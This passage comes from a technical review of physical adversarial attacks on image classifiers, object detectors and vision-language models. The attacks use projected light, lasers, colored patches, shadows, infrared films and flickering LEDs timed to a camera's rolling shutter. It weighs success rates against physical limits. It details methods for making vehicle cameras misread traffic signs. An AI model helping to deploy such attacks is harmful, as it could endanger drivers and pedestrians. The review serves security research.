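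Lovisotto and colleagues attacked two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two traffic sign classifiers, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN. The classifiers received only the part of the image containing the sign. The researchers filmed the sign with a phone from 1 to 12 meters away and up to 30 degrees to either side. A frame counted as a success if the model did not report a stop sign. The table gives the white-box results, with at least 3,438 frames behind each rate. The projector's share assumes white light at 800 lux:

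| Ambient light | Projector's share | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 87% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 82% | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 73% | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 65% | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 57% | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

At 600 lux, the projector could still supply more than half of the light on the sign, but the attack mostly failed against three of the four models. A plainly visible pattern can therefore be too weak to fool a model, and the 60% share in the 1,000-lux example above would not guarantee success.

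The camera's automatic exposure made the attack even harder. As the ambient light rose from 120 to 600 lux, the webcam used to measure the colors shortened its exposure time from 33 to 9 milliseconds. If its gain stayed the same, the projector's contribution to each pixel fell to about a quarter, even though the projector was just as bright.

Full daylight is far outside this range. Lovisotto and colleagues put a sunny day at about 18,000 lux. To supply 87% of the light under those conditions, a projector would have to add 120,000 lux. That would take about 43,000 lumens if all the light fell within a 60-centimeter square, and 330,000 lumens with the beam used in the lecture theater. The brightest projectors Lovisotto and colleagues mention produce tens of thousands of lumens.

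Mask R-CNN was the hardest model to fool. It sometimes recognized the sign from its octagonal outline alone, and even from faint reflections in windows. It was also up to 14 times slower than YOLOv3.

The success rates have some weaknesses. For the two sign classifiers, the paper also contains a second set of figures that are mostly higher, such as 12.8% instead of 7.2% for GTSRB-CNN at 600 lux. The baseline was a sign with no projection, so bright light alone may have caused some of the errors. However, the design of the pattern clearly mattered. All the patterns came from the same projector, but at 120 lux the one computed for GTSRB-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in only 40.5% of frames, compared with 100% for the one computed for YOLOv3.

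### Patterns tested on other models

In dim light, a pattern computed for Mask R-CNN or YOLOv3 often fooled the other detector. At 120 lux, the Mask R-CNN pattern fooled YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, and the YOLOv3 pattern fooled Mask R-CNN in 73.4%. At 300 lux, the rates dropped to 32.0% and 3.6%. Neither detector's pattern fooled GTSRB-CNN in any frame at 120 lux.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried the patterns on Google's commercial image recognition service, whose internals they did not know. At 120 lux, both detector patterns hid the sign in every frame tested. At 600 lux, the YOLOv3 pattern hid it in 23.7% of frames and the Mask R-CNN pattern in 16.7%. The researchers submitted only one frame per second and left out those taken from more than 6 meters away, where the service usually missed even the unaltered sign, so the 120 lux result comes from at most about 150 frames per pattern.

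The projected patterns probably did not cause all of the errors in brighter light. The pattern made for YOLOv3 fooled GTSRB-CNN in 32.5% of frames at 600 lux but in none at 120 lux. At 600 lux, it also fooled the classifier more often than the pattern made for GTSRB-CNN did. Brighter light is unlikely to have made a weakened pattern more effective, so the classifier may have been less accurate on that video regardless of the projection.

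### The road test

Lovisotto and colleagues then mounted the sign at a height of 2 meters beside a private road and placed the projector about 2 meters in front of it. Shortly before sunset, with 120 lux of ambient light, they drove toward the sign at 10 to 15 kilometers per hour with the headlights on. They reused the patterns computed indoors for the same light level. The attack succeeded in 100% of frames against both sign classifiers and in more than 77% against each of the two detectors.

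The recording began 18 meters from the sign and ended at about 7 meters, when the sign left the picture. A car covers that distance in roughly three to four seconds at this speed. The phone recorded 240 frames per second, so one approach produced several hundred nearly identical frames. The test is small, but it is good evidence that an indoor pattern can work outdoors at dusk.

The researchers concluded that an attacker could operate in ambient light below about 400 lux, as on dark overcast days or around sunrise and sunset. Their measurements support this for at most YOLOv3 and LISA-CNN, because the attack on Mask R-CNN had already collapsed at 300 lux. They considered the light from ordinary headlights negligible compared with the projector's, but expected high beams to weaken the attack.

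### Outdoor evidence since SLAP

SLAP tested networks from its time, so its success rates cannot predict how a current car would respond. The physical limit depends less on the model, and later work with visible projectors has done little to overcome it. At about the same time as SLAP, Gnanasambandam and colleagues did take their projector outdoors, where a classifier labelled a metal stop sign "Speed 30". They presented this as a proof of concept, not a survey of light levels.

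Zhou, Yan and Liu extended the approach to curved surfaces, using a model of how a flat picture bends when it falls on a car. They projected a checkerboard onto the car, marked where its corners landed, and interpolated between these points. The tests took place indoors on a remote-controlled car at one-tenth scale. The attack hid the car in every frame at 100 lux when the camera was 1.5 to 2 meters away and within 7.5 degrees of straight behind. Averaged over the tested angles at 1.5 meters, the car went undetected in the following share of frames:

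| Ambient light | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

At 500 lux, Mask R-CNN missed the car less often with the attack than without it. Zhou, Yan and Liu repeat the claim that such attacks are possible up to 400 lux.

They also treat their setup as equivalent to an attack on a real car from 15 to 25 meters. This is reasonable for the camera's view but not for the light. A full-size car has 100 times the surface area of the model, so lighting the same portion of it equally brightly would take a 300,000-lumen projector instead of their 3,000-lumen one.

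More recent projector attacks still have practical limits. Han and colleagues write that *VIPA*'s limitations restrict its use in uncontrolled or time-sensitive settings. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) describes an earlier attack by Daimo and colleagues on software that estimates distance from a single image. Their patterns did worse on real objects than in simulation, because reflectance, ambient light and camera noise are hard to simulate.

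Phantoms are less sensitive to daylight. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021) projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove past with a commercial driver-assistance camera, making 20 drives for every hour of the day. The camera accepted some of the projected signs at all hours, but most often in the evening and at night. A phantom only has to be recognizable, whereas a pattern like SLAP's has to override the appearance of a real sign. The camera also ignored color and accepted a black-and-white speed limit sign, so washed-out colors probably mattered little.

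Other attacks work in daylight without projecting visible light. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) blocks sunlight rather than trying to outshine it. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) used an infrared laser and achieved success rates of at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle.

### Alignment and the projector's position

The projector and the sign both stand still, so the projected pattern stays aligned with the sign as a car approaches. The car's movement changes only the angle and size at which the sign appears in its camera's image, and SLAP's calculation allows for both.

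The driving tests are consistent with this, but only at low speeds, 10 to 15 kilometers per hour for SLAP and about 25 for Nassi and colleagues. The SLAP test also avoided much of the motion blur that a car's camera might record, because it filmed at 240 frames per second, which limits each exposure to about 4 milliseconds. An ordinary camera at dusk may need 30 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometers per hour moves more than 40 centimeters.

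The attacker has less freedom in where to put the projector. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated how far away a projector could stand and still add 800 lux, the amount that worked under 120 lux of ambient light. The maximum was 7.5 meters for a 5,000-lumen model and 13 meters for a 12,000-lumen model costing about $44,000, though they tested neither. Increasing the light by a factor of 2.4 therefore increased the distance by a factor of only about 1.7.

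Aiming also gets harder with distance. Each of the 25 cells across SLAP's pattern is 2.4 centimeters wide on the sign. At 2 meters, turning the projector by 0.7 degrees shifts the pattern by one cell, while at 13 meters 0.1 degrees is enough. The projector also needs a clear line of sight to the sign, and people nearby can see a strong projection and intervene, as *Invisible Reflections* points out.

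If the illuminated object moves, the projector has to follow it. Zhou, Yan and Liu state that their attack works only on objects that are stationary or moving slowly relative to the projector, and they consider parked cars and traffic cones more suitable targets than moving traffic. The object's speed therefore matters more than the speed of the car whose camera is under attack.

Nassi and colleagues mounted a portable projector on a drone, which gave them some freedom in where to position it. It projected a 90-kilometer-per-hour speed limit sign onto a building beside a city road with a limit of 30, and the driver-assistance system in a passing car displayed 90. A little drift was harmless because the image did not have to line up with an existing sign. The same drift would put the colors of a pattern like SLAP's in the wrong places.

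## Laser beams, colored spots, shadows and infrared light

The projector attacks described so far depend on hundreds or thousands of small color differences, each of which must land in the right place. A simpler attack puts a single shape on the object, such as a bright stripe, a colored triangle or a shadow. A few numbers for position, size, color and strength describe the shape completely.

### Searching a few numbers

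In *Adversarial Color Projection*, Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) projected a patch of one color onto an object. A patch with four corners needs eight numbers for the corners, three for the color and one for the intensity, or 12 in all. The projector pattern of 256 by 256 pixels discussed earlier needs 196,608 numbers.

With so few numbers, the attacker can manage without the model's internals. A program paints a candidate shape onto a photograph of the object, reads the model's score for the correct label and tries another candidate. In simplified notation, the search looks for the θ that minimizes

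average over t of f_Y(t(S(x, θ)))

Here x is the photograph, θ is the list of numbers, S paints the shape onto the photograph, and f_Y is the score for the correct label Y. The random change t slightly alters the brightness, position or color, and serves the same purpose as the random views in SLAP.

Hu and colleagues used particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidates through the possible values. Each candidate has a velocity v, which the program updates at every step:

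v ← ω · v + c₁ · r₁ · (own best − θ) + c₂ · r₂ · (swarm best − θ)

θ ← θ + v

The first term keeps the candidate moving in the same direction. The other two pull it toward the best values it has found and the best values any candidate has found. The weights ω, c₁ and c₂ are fixed, while r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The search stops once the model's top label changes.

The method used to search for an effective light pattern seems to matter little. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) compared four search methods on images of German traffic signs. Their attack shines infrared light on a sign except for a set of small squares, and the search decides where the squares go. In a simulation of very dim surroundings, the four methods fooled the classifier on 86.4% to 90.6% of images on average. The simplest method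 did best. It starts with random squares, replaces half of them at random and keeps the new set only if it brings the model closer to an error. It replaces fewer squares at a time as the search goes on.

Random squares with no search fooled the classifier on 45.4% of images. The search roughly doubled that success rate, but much of the effect came from the light and would have occurred with almost any arrangement. Hu and colleagues give no such baseline for their colored patches.

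### Robust shapes, less choice of label

A broad patch of one color has little fine detail for a camera to blur. If it lands 2 centimeters off target, only a strip along its edge changes, while the same error would shift SLAP's pattern on a stop sign by almost a whole cell. One color is also easier to match in a simulation than hundreds.

An attacker who adjusts only twelve numbers has less control over the resulting label, because those numbers can produce only a small part of the possible changes to a photograph. Perhaps none of those changes leads to the label that a targeted attack needs.

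Zimmer and colleagues provide a direct test, because they varied the number of squares. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded, in a simulation with 2,000 lux of ambient light:

| Squares | Any sign read as any other sign | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.9% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| 32 | 90.6% | 76.8% | 63.5% |
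| 64 | 92.8% | 88.7% | 67.0% |
| 192 | 93.6% | 92.5% | 69.2% |

Going from 16 to 192 squares raised the untargeted rate by 7 percentage points and the rate for the lowest speed limit by 35. The rate for the stop sign rose by only 10, probably because a stop sign looks very different from a speed limit sign. The number of available labels also matters. Against a classifier for American signs, which has fewer labels, 16 squares were enough to produce the lowest speed limit on 99.4% of images.

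With the same total area, squares two pixels wide gave a higher average success rate (88.4%) than single pixels (83.3%), and squares four pixels wide gave the lowest (75.5%).

### Laser beams and color projection

Ranjie Duan and colleagues introduced a laser attack in *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021). The beam appears as a bright stripe, and the attacker describes it by its position, angle, width, color and intensity. *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022) argues that light attacks like this one are less conspicuous than earlier physical attacks. Hu and colleagues object that a laser stripe looks artificial, and chose a broad patch of color partly because it could be mistaken for stray light.

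Both attacks were untargeted, and both used the classifier ResNet50. The simulated tests painted the stripe or patch onto 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Hu and colleagues give these figures for the two attacks:

| Attack | Simulated | Average queries, simulated | Physical, indoors | Physical, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam | 95.1% | 834.0 | 100% | 77.4% |
| Color projection | 97.6% | 597.4 | 100% | 82.1% |

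The indoor rate for color projection comes from 74 samples with objects such as a broom, a jersey and a street sign. The outdoor rate comes from 112 samples of a street sign, and the attack succeeded on 92 of them. The two outdoor rates come from separate experiments, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that color projection works better. Hu and colleagues report no light levels for their outdoor test, although they consider the attack mainly a danger in dim surroundings.

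The simulated tests of color projection also covered only part of the object, using a four-sided patch. In the physical tests, the researchers covered the whole object with colored light, which they considered less conspicuous. They then tested the samples that had fooled ResNet50 on seven other classifiers. The simulated samples fooled these in 53% to 82% of cases and the physical ones in 91% to 100%. The physical percentages are consistent with a set of only 23 samples.

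Real light on the whole object was more disruptive than the simulated patch. The color may have hardly mattered, since plain white light accounted for most of the effect in Nichols and Jasper's experiments, but Hu and colleagues did not test white light.

Their simulation also seems to allow changes that a projector cannot make. They tried 27 colors, which is the number of combinations of three levels each of red, green and blue. If those were the colors, they included black, and a projector cannot darken an object. Even the least effective color, a medium gray, succeeded on 77.8% of images. Intensity had a much larger effect than color, and success rose from 24.6% at an intensity of 0.1 to 97.5% at 0.8.

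### Shadows and reflected sunlight

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong and colleagues simulated shadows on traffic signs and fooled classifiers on 98.23% of American signs and 90.47% of German ones. They also tested real shadows. Hu and colleagues point out that the attacker has to place a piece of cardboard close to the sign, where people may notice it.

*RFLA* (2023), by Donghua Wang and colleagues, instead uses a mirror and colored filters to reflect sunlight onto the object. This helps in daylight, when projectors are too dim. But a flat mirror adds no more light than direct sunlight does, so it can at most double the light on a sign that already faces the sun. The spot stands out far more on a shaded sign.

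Both methods need sunlight, and its direction changes by about a quarter of a degree per minute. The spot from a fixed mirror 5 meters away therefore drifts roughly 2 centimeters per minute, and a shadow also drifts.

A car's camera photographs a sign many times as the car approaches, and a single misread frame may have no consequences. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for one shadow that would mislead a classifier throughout the approach. They used sequences of 30 images from a German collection, with each sequence showing one sign as the camera gets closer.

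The corners and opacity of a shadow make up seven numbers for a triangle and nine for a four-sided shape. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which combines the best candidates, changes some of them at random and repeats. A sequence counted as a success if the classifier misread at least a set number of its 30 images. The test set had about 196 sequences:

| Misread images required | Triangular shadow | Four-sided shadow |
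|---|---|---|
| 29 of 30 | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| 27 of 30 | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| 17 of 30 | 84.2% | 87.5% |

All these results are simulated. MohajerAnsari and colleagues used a program to darken the images and cast no real shadows. The simulated shadow also changes size unrealistically. They cropped every image to the sign and resized it so that the sign always appears the same size, but they made the shadow larger from one image to the next. A shadow on a real sign grows in the camera's picture at the same rate as the sign, so it would stay the same size after cropping and resizing. The experiment therefore does not show whether a single fixed shadow would mislead the classifier throughout the approach to the sign.

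The search also rewarded shadows that changed which parts of the image a second neural network focused on. Without this reward, success rates were 11 to 19 percentage points lower. However, the other term in the paper's formula has the wrong sign, so it favors shadows that leave the classifier confident of the correct label. If the program followed the formula, the search without the reward favored less effective shadows, and the comparison exaggerates how much the reward helped.

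In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) also simulated shadows and patches of light on sign images. The most resistant networks contained a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift, turn or rescale the input before the network classifies it.

### Vision-language models under a colored triangle

A vision-language model handles both images and text. CLIP, a widely used type, converts a picture and each candidate label into separate lists of numbers, then chooses the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. Other models use a CLIP component to process images and then write captions or answer questions about them.

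Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, attacked such models with a colored triangle of light. Nine numbers describe it: two for the center of a circle, one for the radius, three for the color and three for the angles at which the corners lie on the circle. A genetic algorithm minimizes

log(p + ε) − H

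where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. H is the entropy, which grows as the model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. The search thus prefers triangles that make the correct label unlikely and leave the model undecided. With 50 candidates per round and up to 200 rounds, it can need about 10,000 evaluations for one picture.

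The simulated test used 300 photographs of everyday scenes and a list of 80 labels. The table compares the share of correct answers with that under ITA, the strongest earlier lighting attack in the comparison:

| Model | No attack | ITA | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 11% |

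Zhao and colleagues then gave pictures altered to fool two of these CLIP models to six captioning and question-answering systems, and had GPT-4 grade the output. Caption scores, which had been between 70% and 79%, fell by 16 to 28 points. The correctness of answers fell by 38 to 57 points, with LLaVA-1.5 dropping from 68% to 24% and OpenFlamingo from 45% to 3%. One model answered that there were about 100 bears in a picture of three. The six systems are open models from 2023 and 2024 with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to the much larger models now in use.

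For the physical tests, the researchers shone a flashlight through a colored plastic sheet and a paper cutout onto household objects. A phone on a tripod filmed each scene for 5 to 7 seconds. They report the share of misclassified frames for example videos, but no overall rate for a stated number of objects. For captions and questions, they give only examples, such as a bowl on a shelf described as "a coffee table with a built-in sink" and a backpack described as a vase.

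The models also ranked differently in the physical tests. OpenAI CLIP did worst in the simulation but was among the models that real light fooled less often, while EVA-CLIP did best in the simulation but was among those fooled more often. The simulated triangle could have any color and lie across the object and the background as if painted on the photograph. A real one takes the color of an available plastic sheet, and its shape depends on the surfaces it falls on. Zhao and colleagues rely mostly on edited pictures to support their claim that vision-language models are highly vulnerable to physical lighting attacks.

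### Why some cameras record infrared light

Humans can see light with wavelengths up to about 700 nanometers, where red ends and infrared begins. The silicon in camera sensors responds to wavelengths up to roughly 1,000 nanometers. Many cameras therefore have a filter that blocks infrared light, which would otherwise distort the colors.

Car manufacturers often leave out the infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to its cost and to poorer performance in dim light, including in detecting lane markings. They give the Tesla Model 3 as an example of a car without one. Infrared attacks on vehicles depend on the filter being absent. The slides for *Invisible Reflections* show an infrared laser that appears in an unfiltered camera's image but not in a filtered one's.

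### Infrared attacks on vehicle cameras and signs

In *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wei Wang and colleagues directed infrared light at vehicle cameras that lacked filters to block it. Zimmer and colleagues cite the work for its fake traffic signals made with infrared LEDs. The attacker has to keep the light aimed at a small camera on a moving car.

*Invisible Reflections* avoids having to aim at a moving target by shining an infrared laser onto the traffic sign. The sign then looks normal to a driver but has a bright spot in the camera's image. Laser light also leaves a grainy pattern called speckle on the surface. A detector based on the physical properties of such reflections caught 96% of the attacks in the paper.

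According to Zimmer and colleagues, laser spots could not produce a label chosen by the attacker because they offer too few possible shapes. They instead place a transparent film printed with black squares in front of an infrared flashlight. The squares cast shadows on the sign, and the light reaches the rest of it. The resulting pattern is about as detailed as one from a coarse projector, and it has no speckle because the method doesn't use a laser.

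The simulation needs only a short formula for the areas that receive infrared:

new value of channel c = V_c + ρ_c · V_red

V_c is the ordinary value of the red, green or blue channel, and V_red is that of the red channel. The factor ρ_c is largest for red and shrinks as the ambient light gets stronger. Zimmer and colleagues measured it on a real sign between 100 and 6,000 lux. With up to 192 squares, their simulated attack on German signs had these success rates per image:

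| Simulated ambient light | Any wrong label | Speed limit read as the lowest limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| 2,000 lux | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.0% | 81.4% |
| 4,000 lux | 67.9% | 41.1% |
| 5,000 lux | 28.6% | 4.7% |

The targeted attack fails sooner as the light increases, because weaker infrared leaves a smaller range of possible changes.

The researchers tested the attack on real signs in about 1,000 lux, using ten patterns for each of five goals. Three goals required a specific wrong label: a lower speed limit, a higher one, or a speed limit in place of a stop sign. The other two were any wrong label and no detection. Indoors, every pattern worked. In a parking lot, nine of ten worked for the lower limit, eight of ten for the higher one, and all ten for each of the other goals. When the researchers drove toward the signs at 10 and 30 kilometers per hour, the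 attack succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the goal and speed.

These results are stronger evidence than the color projection tests that a computed pattern caused the errors. Zimmer and colleagues checked that the classifier still labeled the signs correctly under the infrared lamp without a pattern, so the light alone did not cause the errors. They also used physical light to make the classifier output labels they had chosen, with only a black-box search.

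The claim that the attack works in bright conditions needs qualification. The strongest ambient light in the physical tests was 1,100 lux, a small fraction of full daylight, and the simulated attack largely failed at 5,000 lux. Sunlight also contains infrared, which an unfiltered camera records along with the attacker's. The tests used publicly available datasets and models, so they do not show how a production car would respond.

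A printed film cannot change its pattern during an attack. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) replaces it with an infrared persistence-of-vision display, which the attacker can trigger and reprogram. In such a display, a row of small lamps spins quickly while each lamp switches on and off at set points in the turn. A camera that collects light for a full turn records the complete picture, but one with a much shorter exposure records only the part the lamps draw during that time.

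## Flickering light and the rolling shutter

Attacks with flickering light need a short exposure, unlike those that use a persistence-of-vision display. Each row of the sensor must collect light so briefly that different rows record the lamp at different brightnesses, which leaves stripes in the image.

### From flicker to stripes

Let tᵣ be the delay between one row's start and the next. If the first row starts to collect light at time t₀, row y starts at

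t_y = t₀ + (y − 1) · tᵣ

and collects light for the exposure time tₑ. Let s(t) again stand for the lamp's setting, from 0 for off to 1 for full. The average setting during the exposure of row y is

g(y) = (1/tₑ) · ∫ s(t) dt, from t = t_y to t = t_y + tₑ

and a pixel in that row has the value ρ · l · tₑ · (α + β · g(y)). This is the pixel formula from the first section, with the row written out. All pixels in a row share the same g(y), so the lamp's pattern can vary from top to bottom but not from left to right. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs has a separate s(t) for each color and can produce colored stripes.

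In a camera with 1,080 rows that start exposing 20 microseconds apart, the shutter takes 21.6 milliseconds to pass over all of them. A lamp that varies at 500 Hz completes a cycle every 2 milliseconds, during which the shutter advances 100 rows. The image therefore has a bright stripe every 100 rows, or almost 11 in total.

The strength of the stripes depends on the exposure time. If the lamp's brightness follows a sine wave of frequency f, so that s(t) = ½ + ½ · sin(2πft), the integral gives

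g(y) = ½ + ½ · [sin(πftₑ) / (πftₑ)] · sin(2πf · (t_y + tₑ/2))

The last factor is the sine wave at the middle of the row's exposure. The factor in square brackets is what remains of the wave after the row has averaged over it, and its absolute value scales the contrast of the stripes. At 500 Hz, the example camera would record:

| Exposure time | Rows collecting light at once | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|
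| 0.5 ms | 25 | 0.90 |
| 1 ms | 50 | 0.64 |
| 2 ms | 100 | 0 |
| 3 ms | 150 | 0.21 |
| 4 ms | 200 | 0 |

With an exposure of 2 milliseconds, each row collects light over exactly one flicker cycle, so the stripes disappear. At 3 milliseconds, faint stripes return, with the bright and dark bands swapped.

Slower flicker stays visible at longer exposures. At 100 Hz, a 2-millisecond exposure preserves 94% of the flicker's contrast, but each cycle then covers 500 rows, so only about two cycles fit in the image. The exposure time thus limits how fine a pattern the attacker can produce. Even if the lamp switches on instantly, its light takes tₑ/tᵣ rows to build up to full brightness in the image.

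This attack would work best in moderate light. Cameras shorten their exposure in bright surroundings, which sharpens the stripes, but the ambient light also reduces their contrast. Suppose the example camera exposes for 1 millisecond when the scene receives 1,000 lux in total, and for proportionally less when there is more light. The lamp flickers at 500 Hz and adds 500 lux on average. With no ambient light, the exposure is 2 milliseconds and there are no stripes. With 500 lux of ambient light, the exposure is 1 millisecond and the stripes deviate from the average brightness by up to 32%. With 9,500 lux, the exposure is 0.1 milliseconds, which hardly blurs the stripes, but they deviate by only 5%.

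### Choosing the label of a single photograph

Sayles and colleagues computed a flicker that makes a classifier output a particular wrong label. They lit household objects with programmable LEDs, photographed them with a phone and gave the pictures to the classifier ResNet-101.

Their simulation of the light and the camera starts from two photographs of the object, one in ambient light and one with the LEDs also at full brightness. After reversing the camera's gamma, the program subtracts the first from the second to get the LEDs' contribution, I_LED. It then scales each row of that contribution and adds the ambient image, I_amb, back:

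simulated image = I_amb + I_LED · g(y + δ)

The attacker does not know when the camera will take the picture, so the offset δ between the lamp's cycle and the first row is unknown. The flicker's period equals the time the camera takes to capture one image, so changing the offset shifts the whole pattern up or down, and stripes that leave at one edge reappear at the other.

The program stores the flicker as a list of brightness values, each lasting one row of the image after it is shrunk to 252 rows. With three colors, the list has about 770 numbers. That is far more than the 12 that describe a patch of colored light, but far fewer than are needed for a projector pattern.

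Every step of the simulation is differentiable, so a white-box search can compute the flicker much as it would compute a projector pattern. At each iteration, the search draws a random timing offset and random rotations, distances, brightness changes and color errors, then adjusts the flicker to raise the target label's score under those conditions. The finished signal should then work no matter when the camera takes the picture.

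Sayles and colleagues computed a separate signal for each exposure setting, rather than treating exposure time as another random quantity. They assumed the attacker would select the right signal on the spot. They also computed separate signals for different ambient light levels, because a search over widely different levels failed to find a signal that worked.

The stripes cannot make a classifier output every label, so the researchers first ran a short untargeted search to see which wrong labels scored highest. They discarded near-synonyms, such as "cup" for a coffee mug, and chose their targets from the rest. Success rates in simulation still varied widely. The classifier labeled the mug "perfume" in 99% of simulated images and "pill bottle" in 23%, and it labeled a soccer ball "pinwheel" in 96% and "thimble" in 10%.

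In the physical tests, the classifier recognized the objects in all photographs taken without the attack. With the attack, it gave the target label to about 94% of photographs at exposures of 1/750 second or shorter, but the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second. The phone's images have 3,024 rows, which the camera starts exposing about 10 microseconds apart. At 1/750 second, an abrupt change in the lamp's light blurs over 133 rows, or 4% of the image height. At 1/250 second, it blurs over 13%.

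In a harder test, the researchers moved the camera around the mug. The classifier gave the target label, "perfume", to 84% of 167 photographs taken at 1/2000 second, which is the best-known result. At 1/750 second, with a signal computed for that exposure, the rate was 72% of 194 photographs. Plain light is unlikely to have caused such a specific error, so these results are good evidence that the computed flicker worked. However, they cover few objects, and "perfume" had proved an easy label to produce.

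Sayles and colleagues suggest that an attacker could take over a smart bulb to deceive a home camera or a face recognition system, but they tested their signal, which changes every 120 microseconds, only with their own LEDs and electronics. They expected the attack to be useful mainly in dim or controlled indoor light.

### Why the stripes drift on a moving car's camera

A driving system might ignore a label that keeps changing as the car approaches a sign. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore tried to produce the same wrong label in consecutive frames. Their system, GhostStripe, lights a traffic sign with a nearby flickering LED lamp.

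Continuously replaying a signal like that of Sayles and colleagues does not work well, because most cameras pause between frames. With an exposure of 0.5 milliseconds, the 1,080-row example camera captures a frame in about 22 milliseconds, but at 30 frames per second it starts a new one only every 33.3 milliseconds. If the lamp replays a 22-millisecond signal without a break, the second frame starts 11 milliseconds into a replay, and the stripes shift by about half the image height. GhostStripe inserts a pause after each replay so that the signal repeats exactly once per frame.

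The match has to be very close. Many video cameras sold as running at 30 frames per second run at 29.97. A lamp set to 30 would gain 33 microseconds on such a camera with every frame, and the stripes in the example would drift by 50 rows per second.

The car's movement causes a second kind of drift. The classifier receives only the part of the image that contains the sign, and the sign grows and shifts upward in the image as the car approaches. The number of rows it covers is

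rows = (focal length · sign height / distance) · (rows on sensor / sensor height)

In the camera that Guo and colleagues used, a sign 75 centimeters high would cover about 100 rows at 30 meters and 300 rows at 10 meters. Stripes that stay still in the image would therefore fall on different parts of the sign in each frame. To prevent this, a laser rangefinder beside the road measures the distance to the car, and a program calculates which rows the sign occupies. GhostStripe then starts the signal when the shutter reaches the sign. It stretches the signal to the sign's current height, because calculating a new one for each frame would take too long.

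### The two versions of GhostStripe

GhostStripe1 needs no access to the car. Its lamp flickers at a rate matched to the camera's frame rate, so the stripes stay in the same place on the sign from frame to frame. The attack is untargeted: the attacker cannot choose the wrong label, because it depends on where the stripes fall, which depends on when the lamp started.

GhostStripe2 also synchronizes the signal with the start of each frame. A sensor clamped around the camera's power wire detects regular spikes in the current and reports them to the lamp by radio. In tests on two cameras of the same model, the stripes landed within 6 rows of their intended position in a 1,088-row frame. The attacker can then choose the label, but someone has to install the sensor in the car first. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest mechanic could do this.

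Both versions worked with a white-box search and with a black-box search that relied only on the classifier's labels and confidence scores. The black-box search used 5 to 10 stripes of equal height, so it had to find at most 30 numbers.

The main test took place on a real road in the daytime, under partly cloudy skies. The researchers drove toward a stop sign at about 10 kilometers per hour with the camera behind the windshield. In the table, the last column gives the share of frames with the most common wrong label or, for GhostStripe2, the label chosen in advance ("priority road"). The figures are averages over several drives unless otherwise stated:

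| Light on the sign | Any wrong label | Same wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random colored stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Computed signal without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1, white-box | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe1, black-box | 73.4% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2 timed for one fixed distance | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2, white-box | at least 89.5% on every drive | 83.2% |
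| GhostStripe2, black-box | at least 89.5% on every drive | 82.4% |

The often-quoted figures are higher because they come from the drives where the attacks worked best. In those drives, the classifier gave the same wrong label in up to 94% of frames with GhostStripe1 and up to 97% with GhostStripe2.

Random stripes caused almost no errors, so neither the extra light nor the mere presence of stripes explains the results. Few of the experiments with projectors and colored light have such a clear control. The table also shows that without timing control, the computed signal still caused an error in more than half of the frames, but the labels kept changing, so it would be of little use to someone who wants a car to read one particular sign.

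GhostStripe1's median rate for causing any wrong label was 96.8%, well above its mean of 81.5%. The attack therefore worked very well on most drives but poorly on a few, probably because the stripes happened to settle in an unfavorable position.

The results also depended on the sign. In a test with a stationary camera, the researchers found six suitable false labels for the stop sign but only one for the triangular yield sign, and the black-box version of GhostStripe1 never changed the yield sign's label.

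### Exposure time, daylight and visible flicker

GhostStripe2 did worse when the car was far away. At the greatest distance, 46.7% of frames had the chosen label, compared with more than 80% within 25 meters. At long range, the lamp's light is weaker in the image and the stripes' blur covers a larger share of the sign. The road test assumed an exposure of 1 millisecond, during which the shutter advances 33 rows, or a third of the sign's height at 30 meters and a ninth at 10 meters. The car's speed made no noticeable difference at the three speeds tested, from 10 to 30 kilometers per hour.

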